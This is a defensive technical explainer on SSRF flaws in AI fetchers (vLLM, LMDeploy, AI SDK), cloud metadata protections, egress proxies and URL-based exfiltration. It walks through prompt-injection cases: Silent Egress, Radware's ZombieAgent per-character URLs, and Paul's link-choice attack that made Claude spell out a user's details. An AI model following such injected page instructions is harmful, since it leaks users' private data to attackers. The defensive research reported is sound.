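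The similarly named mcp-fetch-server has had two flaws in its address checks within a year. In December 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025) reported that attackers could bypass its private-address validation. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025) lists only releases before 1.1.0 as affected. Version 1.1.0 turned out to have CVE-2026-141591, the flaw in its validation functions that OffSeq describes. Version 1.2.0 fixes it.

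The Model Context Protocol's guidance advises developers not to write their own address validation, because custom parsers often miss alternative encodings of an address. A maintained library can also have bugs, but one fix reaches everyone who uses it.

### Three parsers in vLLM

Even a correct check is useless if the request goes to a different host from the one checked. vLLM had this problem twice after its developers first added a host restriction.

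Like LMDeploy, vLLM downloads images, audio and video from URLs that users supply. In the original flaw, CVE-2025-6242, it did so without adequate limits on the host. In Corgea's example, an attacker makes vLLM call an internal management service and report false memory use, which could cause the system to add or remove servers wrongly, or even shut down. CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists versions from 0.5.0 up to the fix in 0.11.0 as affected. The fix added an option, `--allowed-media-domains`, that lets an operator list the permitted hostnames. If the list is empty, vLLM skips the check.

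In January 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) reported a way around vLLM's list of permitted hosts. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains, vLLM extracted the hostname with `urlparse`, from Python's standard library, and compared it with the list. If the hostname was permitted, vLLM passed the original URL to its web client, which parsed it again with urllib3. The two parsers follow different standards and treat backslashes differently, so an attacker could write a URL in which `urlparse` found a permitted host and urllib3 found a different one.

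The developers switched the check to urllib3, so that it matched the client. But vLLM also has an asynchronous download function, which lets the server do other work while it waits for a file. That function uses a different client, aiohttp, which parses URLs with a third library, yarl. OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026) reported the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-25960, in March. The two libraries read `https://allowed.example\@other.example/` as follows:

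| Library | Used for | Host | How it treats the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| urllib3 | The check | allowed.example | `\@other.example/` is part of the path |
| yarl | The request | other.example | `allowed.example\` is a username |

The check approved `allowed.example`, but the request went to `other.example`. Rejecting URLs that contain usernames would not have helped, because urllib3 didn't find a username in this one. The flaw affected versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0, and version 0.17.0 fixed it.

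`urlparse` reads this URL the same way as yarl, so the original check would have matched the asynchronous client here. After the switch to urllib3, the check matched the other client but no longer the asynchronous one. No single parser could have matched both clients as long as each parsed the original text again.

The check and the connection must therefore interpret the URL the same way. One way to ensure this is to discard the original text after parsing and give the client a URL rebuilt from the parsed parts, as later vLLM code reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (2026) does. The example becomes `https://allowed.example/%5C@other.example/`, in which the slash ends the hostname for any of these parsers. A fetcher can also refuse URLs with backslashes, spaces or control characters, since a properly written URL doesn't contain them.

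Alternatively, the client can check the address just before it opens a connection. It has finished parsing the URL by then, so the check applies to the host it will contact. This can enforce the ban on non-public addresses, but a list of permitted hostnames still requires consistent parsing.

The same April advisory reports another flaw, CVE-2026-34753, in vLLM's batch jobs. Each line of a batch file could link to an audio recording in its file_url field, and the function that downloaded the recording checked only the URL's scheme. The function didn't use the protected download code, so it could reach any host even if the operator had set an allowlist. Version 0.19.0 fixed this.

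### DNS rebinding

A hostname's owner controls its DNS records and can change them at any time. In DNS rebinding, the owner changes the address between the check and the connection. A fetcher that looks up the hostname twice could be attacked like this (the times are illustrative):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check looks up `files.supplier.example` |
| 20 ms | The supplier's DNS server returns a public address and marks the answer as valid for zero seconds |
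| 21 ms | The check approves the URL |
| 22 ms | The web client looks up the same hostname, because the earlier answer has expired |
| 42 ms | The DNS server returns 169.254.169.254 |
| 43 ms | The client connects to the metadata service |

Both programs agree on the hostname, so consistent parsing doesn't prevent this attack. Mohiuddin's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force notes that blocking the metadata service's literal address doesn't prevent it either.

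The remedy is address pinning, in which the fetcher looks up the hostname once, checks the results and connects only to an address it has checked. It has to check every result, because a hostname can have several IPv4 and IPv6 addresses and a client may try another if the first doesn't respond. If the fetcher checked only the first, an attacker could list a public address followed by a private one.

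Replacing the hostname in the URL with the checked address removes a name that the connection still needs. One machine can host many websites and uses the hostname in the request to select one, and the site's certificate also has to match that name. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* warns that connecting to a stored address can break the certificate match. Some developers may then be tempted to turn off certificate checks, which would let anyone on the network path impersonate the site. It is better to keep the URL unchanged and supply the checked address through the web client's connection settings, which most clients allow.

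Pinning also fails if the request goes through a proxy that looks up the hostname itself, so the proxy has to do the checking. FastMCP has a mode for this, which refuses the request if no configured proxy would handle it.

Some fetchers check a URL's hostname without first resolving it to an IP address. The patch for CVE-2025-5276 in the Markdown converter from the previous section tested whether the hostname in the URL was a private address. That catches `http://10.0.0.5/` but not an ordinary-looking hostname that resolves to 10.0.0.5. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites this patch as an example of an insufficient repair, after a user commented that it had inherited the bypasses of the project it came from.

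### Checking every redirect

LMDeploy's guard against private addresses checked only the URL that the user supplied. In CVE-2026-63764, the redirect flaw described earlier, the web client followed the redirect without running the guard again. Even a complete list of blocked ranges would not have stopped the attack, because the internal address appears only in the server's reply. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* lists versions through 0.14.0 as affected. According to OX Security, the maintainers did not respond for 36 days, so a company running LMDeploy could not rely on a quick fix.

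Pentest-Tools' *MLflow Webhook SSRF* (2026) describes a redirect-bypass flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, and marks it as one that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited.

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends disabling redirects. vLLM's *Security* suggests the same and provides a setting for it. This simple rule suits a service that downloads images from a few known hosts, but an assistant that opens arbitrary links would lose access to many ordinary pages.

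Such an assistant should turn off automatic redirects in the web client and handle each redirect in its own code. If a redirect contains only a path, such as `/new-page`, the assistant must combine it with the current URL before checking the result. It should repeat every check for each redirect, including the DNS lookup. It should also limit the number of redirects, as MDN recommends, because two pages can redirect to each other forever.

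The fetcher should also refuse a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP. This rule alone would have blocked the redirect from an HTTPS page to the unencrypted metadata service in the attack on ChatGPT's Actions.

### Credentials and other headers

A fetcher often sends an API key, for instance to download a generated image from a model provider. If the provider's reply contains an attacker's URL, or redirects to one, a poorly written fetcher sends the key there. The attacker's site can have an ordinary public address, so the address checks don't prevent this.

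The fetcher should therefore send credentials only to the origin they belong to, meaning the same scheme, hostname and port. When a redirect leads to another origin, the AI SDK toolkit removes every header the caller supplied except the user-agent. It does not restore the credentials if a later redirect leads back. If it did, an attacker's site could redirect the fetcher back to the provider, at a path the attacker chose, with the key attached.

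AI SDK's newer function for untrusted URLs withholds credentials even from the first request, unless the URL matches an origin in the developer's own configuration. An older function still sends credentials with the first request, and developers have to switch to the newer one themselves.

Other headers can be dangerous even if they contain no secret. The attacks on ChatGPT's Actions and Copilot Studio both added a header that Azure's metadata service requires. AI SDK removes such headers, along with cookies and the headers that proxies use to describe the original sender.

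### Time, size and content type

A URL that passes every address check can still lead to an enormous file or a server that sends one byte every few seconds. vLLM's documentation warns that such downloads can exhaust memory, disk space or network capacity.

A server can declare a small file and send a large one, so the fetcher should count the bytes as they arrive. It should also count them after decompression, for the same reason that a gateway limits the unpacked size of an archive. The time limit has to cover the whole operation, because a timeout that restarts with each new byte won't stop a slow download.

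Restricting the content type stops an image fetcher from passing on text, such as a reply from an internal service. The server sets the content type, so the fetcher should check the file's contents too. The restriction helps less for a tool that reads web pages, because many internal services also reply in HTML or plain text.

An attacker can also use error messages to map internal ports. The fetcher can give users the same message for a refused connection and a timeout and keep the details in its log, although differences in response time may still reveal which one occurred.

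### What AI SDK checks by default

AI SDK implements most of these rules, but the strongest one, looking up the hostname in DNS and checking the address it resolves to, is off by default. When AI SDK downloads a URL from a provider's response, it rejects private, loopback and link-local addresses, and hostnames such as `localhost` and those ending in `.internal`. It repeats these checks at each redirect. Without the DNS lookup, it refuses `http://10.0.0.5/` but accepts a hostname that resolves to 10.0.0.5.

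An optional package called guarded-fetch closes this gap. It looks up all the host's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, refuses the request if any falls in a blocked range, and otherwise connects using the same results. After installing it, developers must still supply it separately for each kind of download.

The documentation also states other limits:

- The package runs only on Node.js 20.19 or later, so it doesn't protect applications on Deno, Bun or Cloudflare Workers.
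- On its own, it doesn't separate credentials by origin or limit the size of a response.
- It treats automatic redirects as errors, so developers need AI SDK's own download functions to follow them safely.
- It skips both the URL and DNS checks for any origin that the developer marks as trusted.

Trusted origins should therefore come only from the developer's configuration. If a program trusted an origin because it appeared in a model's output or a provider's reply, an attacker could switch the protection off.

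Making DNS protection optional helps because the toolkit has to run in environments where this package doesn't work. But a developer who reads that AI SDK validates URLs could easily assume it also checks which IP addresses hostnames resolve to. AI SDK is stricter when it logs in to a remote MCP server. When running on a server, it blocks untrusted login addresses unless the developer has supplied a fetch function that checks DNS when it connects. Applying the same policy to file downloads would be safer but would break applications that currently work without the package.

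Developers can test their own setup by pointing a hostname they control at a loopback address where a harmless test page is running, then having the application fetch a URL at that hostname. If the page's log shows a visit, the DNS check is missing or doesn't cover that download. Developers can also test whether the checks run again after a redirect by having the application fetch a public page that redirects to the test page.

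### Allowlists and blocklists

OWASP recommends an allowlist for the scheme, port and destination. It advises against relying on blocklists or text patterns to prevent server-side request forgery, because attackers have ready-made collections of ways to bypass them. The Model Context Protocol's guidance is to block private and reserved IP ranges, which seems to be the opposite approach.

Allowlists and denylists suit different fetchers. A service that downloads product photographs from three hosts should allow those hosts and refuse everything else. An assistant that summarises any page a user links to can't list its hosts in advance, so it can only block the addresses it must never reach. OWASP's warning applies most strongly to filters on the text of a URL, because the alternative notations defeat them. A check on the numeric address at the moment of connection is much harder to evade,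 provided the blocked ranges are complete.

An allowlist isn't sufficient by itself. Both of vLLM's parser flaws allowed requests to bypass an allowlist. A permitted site may also redirect the fetcher elsewhere, or its DNS records may change to point to a private address. A fetcher with an allowlist should therefore check addresses and redirects too. If it needs to reach one internal service, the operator can permit that service's exact scheme, hostname and port without opening the whole private network.

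Hostname comparison can also fail because of Unicode transformations, in which software converts one character into another (OWASP, 2024). Some clients convert the full-width digits and dots found in East Asian text into ordinary ones, so a check made before the conversion tests a different hostname from the one the client contacts. The comparison should use the converted hostname and require an exact match.

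The Model Context Protocol's guidance on server-side request forgery covers clients that fetch login addresses supplied by a malicious MCP server. It doesn't address the more familiar case of an MCP server whose tool fetches a URL chosen by a model. Under the guidance, clients that run on a server "must" consider the risk, but only "should" require HTTPS, block certain IP address ranges and check redirects. The technical advice is also sound for tools, and a developer could apply it there without changing the protocol.

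### Warnings in tool descriptions

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent harmful tool calls without changing the MCP server's code. Their system, SPELLSMITH, targets flaws in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a web request or a system command. They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and found that the average repair changed about 204 lines of code. Of the 41 repairs they classified, four left the flaw exploitable.

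An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool. In a sample of 1,856 tools, only 7% of descriptions contained any security guidance. SPELLSMITH uses a tool's description and parameters to estimate what could go wrong, then adds a warning that names the risk and the kinds of request to refuse. Before each call, it also prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments look dangerous, a step Shi and colleagues call reflection.

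They tested GPT-4o, now an old model, with 792 attack prompts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong risk | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the risk SPELLSMITH identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures, at least one attempt succeeded for one of the 792 prompts (0.13%). Reflection accounted for most of the reduction, since it cut the success rate to 2.19% even with the original descriptions.

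A warning about the wrong risk worked better than a general one and nearly as well as the correct one. This suggests that the warnings largely made the model more cautious overall, which might also lead it to refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues report no test of ordinary tasks, so the effect on users is unknown. Only three of the 53 vulnerabilities they collected involved server-side request forgery, so the results are weak evidence about URL fetching. The attack prompts also came from a fixed set, whereas Sun and colleagues showed with VIPER-MCP that an attacker can revise a prompt until the model makes the call.

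Even a model that always followed the advice could not enforce the rules in this section, because it has only the URL. The hostname `files.supplier.example` does not show whether DNS will return an internal address half a second later or whether the page will redirect. Only the program that makes the connection receives that information.

A check in the fetcher's code applies to every request, however persuasive the prompt was. The check can have bugs, as vLLM's did, but developers can reproduce a bug, fix it and add a test. Warnings are still useful to a company that depends on someone else's MCP server and can't change its code, as long as the company doesn't treat them as a substitute for a check on the connection.

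## Network and cloud limits on a fetcher

A check in the fetcher's code covers only the requests that pass through it. vLLM's batch jobs used a download function that skipped the protected code, and LMDeploy's guard did not run again after a redirect. Operators can contain such mistakes with egress control, a network rule that limits which destinations a server can contact. The rule also covers libraries that make requests their users don't know about.

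Cutting off all network access would be safest, but it makes an agent less useful, as simedw (2026) points out in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. An agent with unrestricted access can send secrets to any server or query the metadata service. The usual compromise is an outbound proxy, a server that makes connections for the fetcher and refuses some destinations.

### The path of a request

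An isolated fetcher only downloads pages. It runs in its own network segment, stores no customer data and has a cloud identity with almost no permissions. Suppose the supplier's link redirects to 10.0.0.5, an internal server:

1. The application sends the link to the fetcher. The fetcher can reply, but it can't open connections to the application or any other internal server.
2. The fetcher's own URL check should refuse the redirect, but suppose a bug lets it through.
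3. A firewall lets the fetcher connect only to the proxy. If a library ignores the proxy and tries 10.0.0.5 directly, the firewall drops the connection.
4. If the fetcher does use the proxy, the proxy looks up the hostname, checks the resulting address and connects only to that address. It refuses 10.0.0.5.
5. If the proxy's check also fails, the connection still goes nowhere, because the proxy's segment has no route to internal servers.

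The proxy therefore stops this link at step 4. The firewall in step 3 is still necessary because programs usually read the proxy's address from an environment variable, which a library may ignore. For an HTTPS page, the fetcher sends the proxy only a hostname and port, then encrypts the rest, so the proxy can check the address but not the path unless it decrypts the traffic.

Operators need to know when a product checks the address. Permit.io's *Security* describes a proxy for AI agents that denies requests by default and looks up a hostname only after a rule permits the request. Its initial check covers only the target as written, so an operator should confirm that it checks again after the lookup. A fetch tool from Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers (isolated environments on a shared machine), refuses non-public addresses when it connects directly. When Docker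 Desktop's proxy handles the request, the proxy's own policy applies.

Network rules can also block requests that application checks miss. Cisco's *SSRF protection* describes how its DefenseClaw software looks up the hostname of a webhook (a URL that a program notifies of events) when an administrator configures it. A hostname whose address changes later could pass that check, but a firewall would still block the request if the new address were private. Cisco's *Rule compiler* gives a sample firewall configuration that denies everything except two named sites. The software only generates the firewall commands, so an administrator must run them for the configuration to take effect.

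### Why a cloud firewall misses the metadata service

If the link redirects to 169.254.169.254 instead, the cloud's network firewall may not stop the request. On Google Cloud, network firewall rules never apply to traffic between a machine and its metadata server, because the machine also depends on that server for DNS and the time. *ECS on EC2* (2025), by the security company Latacora, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) network firewalls can't block the metadata service either.

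A forged metadata request may also bypass the proxy. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* says to bypass proxies when querying the service. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting metadata server access issues* tells operators behind a proxy to add the service's addresses to the NO_PROXY variable. A fetcher that uses this variable sends the forged request straight to the service. If the fetcher doesn't need metadata, the operator should leave those addresses out of NO_PROXY. The proxy also needs protection, since it usually runs on a cloud machine with its own metadata service.

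A firewall in the machine's operating system can block all programs, or all but a few, from reaching the cloud metadata service. On Google Cloud, it should block only the web ports, 80 and 443, because machines there also send DNS queries to the service's address, 169.254.169.254.

Azure has a second service of this kind, called WireServer, at 168.63.129.16. That address is outside the reserved ranges listed in the previous section, so a fetcher that accepts any public address would accept it. Microsoft says a firewall rule inside the machine normally restricts WireServer to administrators, which is a good reason not to run a fetcher with administrator rights.

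### Tokens and hop limits on AWS

Version 1 of AWS's metadata service answers a plain GET request, the kind that browsers and image loaders send. Version 2 requires two steps, which AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains:

1. A program sends a PUT request with a header stating how long it wants a token to last, up to six hours. The service returns a secret token.
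2. The program includes that token in a header of each later request.

A fetcher that can send only GET requests can't obtain a token from version 2 of the metadata service. Version 2 would normally have refused the credentials request in the attack on Sysdig's decoy server, because an image loader sends a GET request without a token. It also won't issue a token to a request with an X-Forwarded-For header, which blocks many requests that come through a misconfigured proxy.

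Version 2 fails if an attacker controls the method and headers of a request and can read the reply, which could happen if a tool lets a model call any web interface. It also doesn't stop an agent that can run commands on the machine, because the agent can perform both steps itself.

The hop limit restricts how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each network packet carries a counter. Every machine that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the packet is gone when the counter reaches zero. With a limit of 1, the token reaches programs on the machine itself but not those behind a further forwarding step. Latacora tested this limit on containers in Amazon's ECS service:

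| Network mode | How the container connects | Could it reach the metadata service? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | Through a virtual network inside the machine | No | The hop limit is enough |
| awsvpc | Through its own network interface | Yes | Set `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS` to true |
| host | Through the machine's interface | Yes | None that lets the container keep its own cloud identity |

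AWS's defaults don't always provide these protections. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* shows that a new machine accepts both versions of the service unless its launch settings, the account or the machine image requires version 2. Amazon Linux 2023 requires version 2, but AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that this image also sets the hop limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. An operator who chooses this image gets the token requirement but loses the hop limit's protection against containers in bridge mode.

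Account-wide defaults affect only new machines, and whoever launches a machine can override them. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* describes a stricter setting that prevents a machine from launching unless it requires version 2 of the metadata service. Older software may still depend on version 1, so operators can first check AWS's count of version 1 calls. If a fetcher needs no cloud identity or other metadata, turning the metadata service off is simpler.

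### Required headers on Azure and Google Cloud

Google Cloud's metadata service, like Azure's, answers only requests that include a fixed header, which is `Metadata-Flavor: Google` according to *View and query VM metadata*. A redirect can't add a header to a request, so these rules stop an attacker who controls only the URL.

Defenses that require a fixed header fail if users can set headers, as in the attack on ChatGPT's custom GPTs. AWS rejected a fixed header because it had found many real flaws that let attackers set arbitrary headers.

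By default, neither Azure nor Google Cloud limits which programs on a virtual machine can query the metadata service. Microsoft describes Azure's service as open to every process. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* tells operators to sandbox any process that shouldn't have access.

Since November 2025, Azure has offered a stronger protection called the Metadata Security Protocol. An agent inside the machine intercepts each metadata request, identifies the program that sent it and signs the request if the operator's rules allow it. In enforcement mode, the service rejects unsigned requests.

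Turning on enforcement may not be enough, because the default rules leave the instance metadata service open to all users on the machine, according to Microsoft's documentation. Under those rules, the agent would sign a forged request from the fetcher, so the operator has to write an allowlist that excludes the fetcher. Shaik (2025), in *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*, instead describes access as locked down by default. Microsoft's preview-period guide lists the whole feature as off by default and recommends starting in audit mode, which records callers without blocking them.

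### An identity with almost no permissions

If these protections fail, the stolen credentials should be of little use. A fetcher that only returns text to the application needs no cloud permissions, and one that saves pages may need only permission to write to one storage folder. The operator has to set these limits on the identity itself, because although Google Cloud lets a program request a token with a narrower scope, an attacker who forges the request can leave that option out.

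The machine that runs a container also has an identity. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), containers can reach the machine's metadata server by default, according to security guidance from Trend Micro. Enabling a separate GKE metadata server prevents this, except for containers that share the machine's network. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains how operators can then give each application its own identity with narrow permissions.

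Latacora describes ECScape, an attack on AWS that shows why the machine's identity matters. A malicious container takes the machine's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to impersonate the software that manages the containers. It then receives the credentials of every other container on that machine. Limiting the malicious container's own permissions doesn't prevent this, but if a fetcher runs on its own machine, there are no other containers' credentials to steal.

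Removing the identity's permissions doesn't remove other secrets from the metadata service. Google Cloud warns that any process able to query the service can read all its values, including custom ones, so operators should avoid storing passwords there.

### Reading internal wikis as well as the web

Suppose the employee also asks the assistant to check the supplier's quotation against the purchasing rules on the company's wiki. If the same fetcher retrieves both the supplier's page and the wiki, it needs a route to an internal server, and a redirect from the supplier's page could send it over that route.

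With separate fetchers, the web fetcher has no route to the internal network, so the redirect fails. The wiki fetcher can reach only the wiki. The company has to maintain two services, and an instruction on the supplier's page may still lead the model to call the wiki tool.

Per-user authorisation limits what that call can return. The wiki fetcher presents the employee's own login, and the wiki applies its normal permissions. If the fetcher instead used one account that could read everything, any employee could ask the assistant for pages they aren't allowed to open. Even with per-user authorisation, the injected instruction could still target pages the employee can read.

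An exact-origin exception, such as one for `https://wiki.company.example:443`, needs only one fetcher. The firewall then permits only the wiki's address. The fetcher should apply the exception only to requests that start at the wiki. Otherwise, a redirect from a supplier's site to the wiki would pass the check.

Rhumb (2026) recommends recording the target, permitted caller, purpose, reviewer and exposed credentials for each exception that allows internal access. Some products offer much broader exceptions. Docker's `allow_private_ips` setting opens private addresses in general, and the operator must block specific ones. PromptGate's *SSRF Protection* describes a list of trusted hosts for which PromptGate, a proxy for model requests, skips the DNS lookup to save time. If a trusted hostname starts pointing to a different internal server, a firewall is the remaining protection.

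Separate fetchers with per-user authorisation are better for a wiki with confidential pages. An exact-origin exception is reasonable for one internal site that every user of the assistant may read, such as a holiday calendar.

### Permitted services that fetch URLs themselves

If a fetcher is allowed to contact a service that fetches URLs, it gains indirect access to whatever that service can fetch. Many wikis, for example, can preview a link or import an image from a URL. If the fetcher requests `https://wiki.company.example/preview?url=http://10.0.0.9/`, its address check and firewall allow the request because it connects only to the permitted wiki. The wiki's server then contacts 10.0.0.9, which the fetcher couldn't reach directly. Public allowlists have the same problem, since a permitted translation site may be able to open almost any other public page.

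The operator can limit the fetcher to the paths it needs. If the proxy doesn't decrypt HTTPS, the fetcher or the wiki has to enforce that limit. The operator can also apply egress control to the wiki's server.

AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* warns that a virtual router with a default check disabled may also forward packets from elsewhere in the network to the metadata service. AWS recommends configuring such routers to drop those packets.

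### Logs and alerts

The proxy is a good place for the main log because all ordinary web requests pass through it. For each request and redirect, the proxy should record the time, the calling application, the hostname, every resolved address, the address it connected to and whether it allowed the request. The application can add an identifier that links each entry to a user's conversation.

A web fetcher has no legitimate reason to contact a non-public address, so every attempt should trigger an alert, even if a rule blocked it. The security company Rescana recommends alerts for link-local, loopback and private destinations and for well-known service ports. Some alerts will have innocent causes, such as an employee pasting an internal wiki link into the wrong assistant. A request to the metadata service is harder to explain and deserves a faster response.

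The proxy's log doesn't record requests that bypass it. Firewall logs can show blocked attempts to connect directly, but metadata requests must be logged separately. AWS counts calls to version 1 of its metadata service, and Azure has an audit log that includes information about the caller.

Cisco's *Egress observer* describes a tool that lists a machine's established IPv4 connections. It can miss IPv6 connections and requests that finish before it runs. The tool also looks for web domains in agents' skill files and proposes firewall rules. An administrator should review these rules before using them, because a malicious skill file could contain an attacker's domain.

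### What network limits leave open

Blocking private addresses doesn't make a public page trustworthy. If the supplier's public product page contains an instruction to the assistant, the proxy will deliver it with the rest of the page.

Data can also leave through a request to a permitted public host. Cisco's *Block webhook.site exfil* recommends blocking sites that attackers commonly use to collect stolen data and recording each blocked attempt. Blocking those sites won't stop a supplier who collects the data on the website the employee asked the assistant to open.

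## How a requested URL leaks data, and how it is prevented

Suppose the employee comparing suppliers has already shown the assistant two rival offers, for €4,180 and €3,975. An instruction in the supplier's PDF leads the assistant to add those figures to the URL of a specification sheet, so it requests `https://supplier.example/specs?ref=4180-3975`.

The supplier's server receives the whole URL, so the supplier can read both prices in its log. HTTPS hides the prices only from anyone intercepting the traffic, and the checks against server-side request forgery don't stop the request because the address is public. The hostname can carry data too. A lookup of `4180-3975.supplier.example` can reach the supplier's DNS server before any connection opens, so a check for leaks has to run before the lookup.

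Giving the assistant a tool that can only read pages doesn't stop URLs from leaking data. The blogger dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that even a plain GET request sends its path to the server.

### Requests that nobody clicks

If a model's answer contains an embedded image, the chat window downloads the image to display it. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this way to leak data to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the browser where it may load images from. OpenAI added a first check on URLs in December 2023, but Rehberger later found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it.

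Messaging apps make similar requests for link previews, the small boxes with a page's title and picture. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, shows that an agent's message can leak data as soon as it arrives, because the app fetches the link to build the preview. The agent OpenClaw was exposed in its default Telegram configuration, and setting `linkPreview` to `false` stopped the leak. Slack has equivalent settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, which an application can turn off for each message it posts (Willison, 2024).

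An application that blocks images can still leak data through the tools its developers use. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer displayed images from logged answers, so a developer who opened a suspicious conversation to review it could trigger the image request that leaks the data.

The gateway's own inspection can also leak data. If the model has put the rivals' prices into a link in a tool argument, a link scanner such as NeuralTrust's sends those prices to the supplier when it opens the link to check whether the page is safe. Blocking the link after that is too late. The gateway therefore has to establish where a URL came from before opening it. It can fetch a link that the employee typed, but it should look up only the hostname's reputation for a link that the model composed.

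### An experiment with hidden leaks

*Silent Egress*, the February 2026 study by researchers at eBay, measured how often such leaks succeed. A small Qwen model ran on a local machine with secret data in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a page, and the system automatically added the page's text and metadata to the context. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to leak the secret, either whole or in four pieces. The researchers delivered the page directly or through redirects, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

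The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It received none in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked normal, so a filter that checks only answers would have missed them.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. A request reached the attacker in about 99% of the unsplit runs and 77% of the split ones. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, a relative drop of 73%. Later requests could carry the rest of the data, so this doesn't mean that 73% less leaked, and the results don't show how often all four pieces arrived. The study also reports a rate of 15.8% for the first three requests of a split attack, which can't be right as defined because it is lower than the rate for the first request alone.

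The researchers then tested defences against one unsplit attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted data | 100% |
| A system prompt forbidding the model to obey web content | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| An allowlist of four domains | 0% |
| Blocks on IP addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the path | 0% |
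| A filter for words such as "password" and "api_key" | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking values | 0% |

Controls in code clearly did better than instructions to the model, but some of the zeros were easy to achieve because the attacker's domain was not on the allowlist and the attacker's example URL contained "collect", one of the suspicious words. The last filter might also fail against split data. It blocks values longer than ten characters whose entropy, a measure of randomness, exceeds 4 bits per character. A value with *n* different characters can't have an entropy above log2 *n*, so it needs at least 17 different characters to trigger the filter. A four-character piece is too short for the filter to examine. The filter would not have blocked the two prices either.

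The set-up favoured the attacker, with a small model, a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) found that more capable models resist the obvious attacks. But the success rate of individual wordings ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three wordings of one known trick succeeded in about 96% of cases, while building a fresh page around a new trick failed in all 130 attempts.

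### OpenAI's index of public URLs

A more dependable defence is to restrict which URLs the software will request, whatever the model has read. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect elsewhere and a strict list produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through them.

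OpenAI instead checks the exact URL against an index built by its own web crawler. The crawler finds public pages much as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the index contains the URL, the agent can load it automatically. If not, the system either prompts the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

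Under this rule, the supplier's ordinary specification page loads, but the version ending in `4180-3975` does not, because no crawler has indexed it. The index must be built independently of agents' requests. Otherwise, the first request that leaked data would add its own URL to the approved list.

Public URLs can also contain secrets. *The Silent Spill* (2026), which measures sensitive data in public collections of URLs, cites earlier work on security tools that leaked private links through such collections. But requesting a leaked URL again doesn't add anything from the current conversation to the leak, so OpenAI's rule still works.

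OpenAI gives the technical details in an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red's post discussing the paper, ChatGPT seems to treat any URL the user types as safe for that chat. Embrace The Red also warns that a good rule protects only the products whose developers apply it, since the mobile and desktop apps had been left unprotected.

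Before the index, ChatGPT had an intermediate rule that it could open URLs only exactly as provided, without adding parameters. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company got around this by supplying a finished URL for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT then spelled out private data to the server by opening the matching URLs in order, without altering any of them.

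### Anthropic's rule and the gap found in July 2026

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct URLs and can fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation. These can come from the user's messages, results from the developer's own tools, or earlier search or fetch results. URLs printed by Anthropic's code-execution tools don't count, which makes sense because a model could have a program print any URL. A developer's own tool that repeats its input, such as a notebook, could also let the model fetch a URL it had constructed.

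The rule prevents Claude from adding the prices to the supplier's address. But it relies on a URL revealing nothing about the user if someone else wrote it. That holds when there is one link to open, but when a page offers 26 links and the model picks one because of something in its memory, the choice reveals information.

Ayush Paul showed this in July 2026 with a website for an invented coffee shop. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that visitors identifying themselves as Claude got a page claiming that AI assistants had to authenticate by finding the user's profile letter by letter. The page had a link for each letter, and each link led to another set of links. Claude was allowed to follow them because they came from a page it had fetched. Its requests left the user's name, home city and employer in the server's log.

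Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the attack on a test agent with 37 links per page, enough for letters, digits and hyphens, and recovered an API key. Each character took one request, with one or two seconds between requests, so a 40-character key would take about a minute. Tencent had instructed its agent to follow directions on web pages, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

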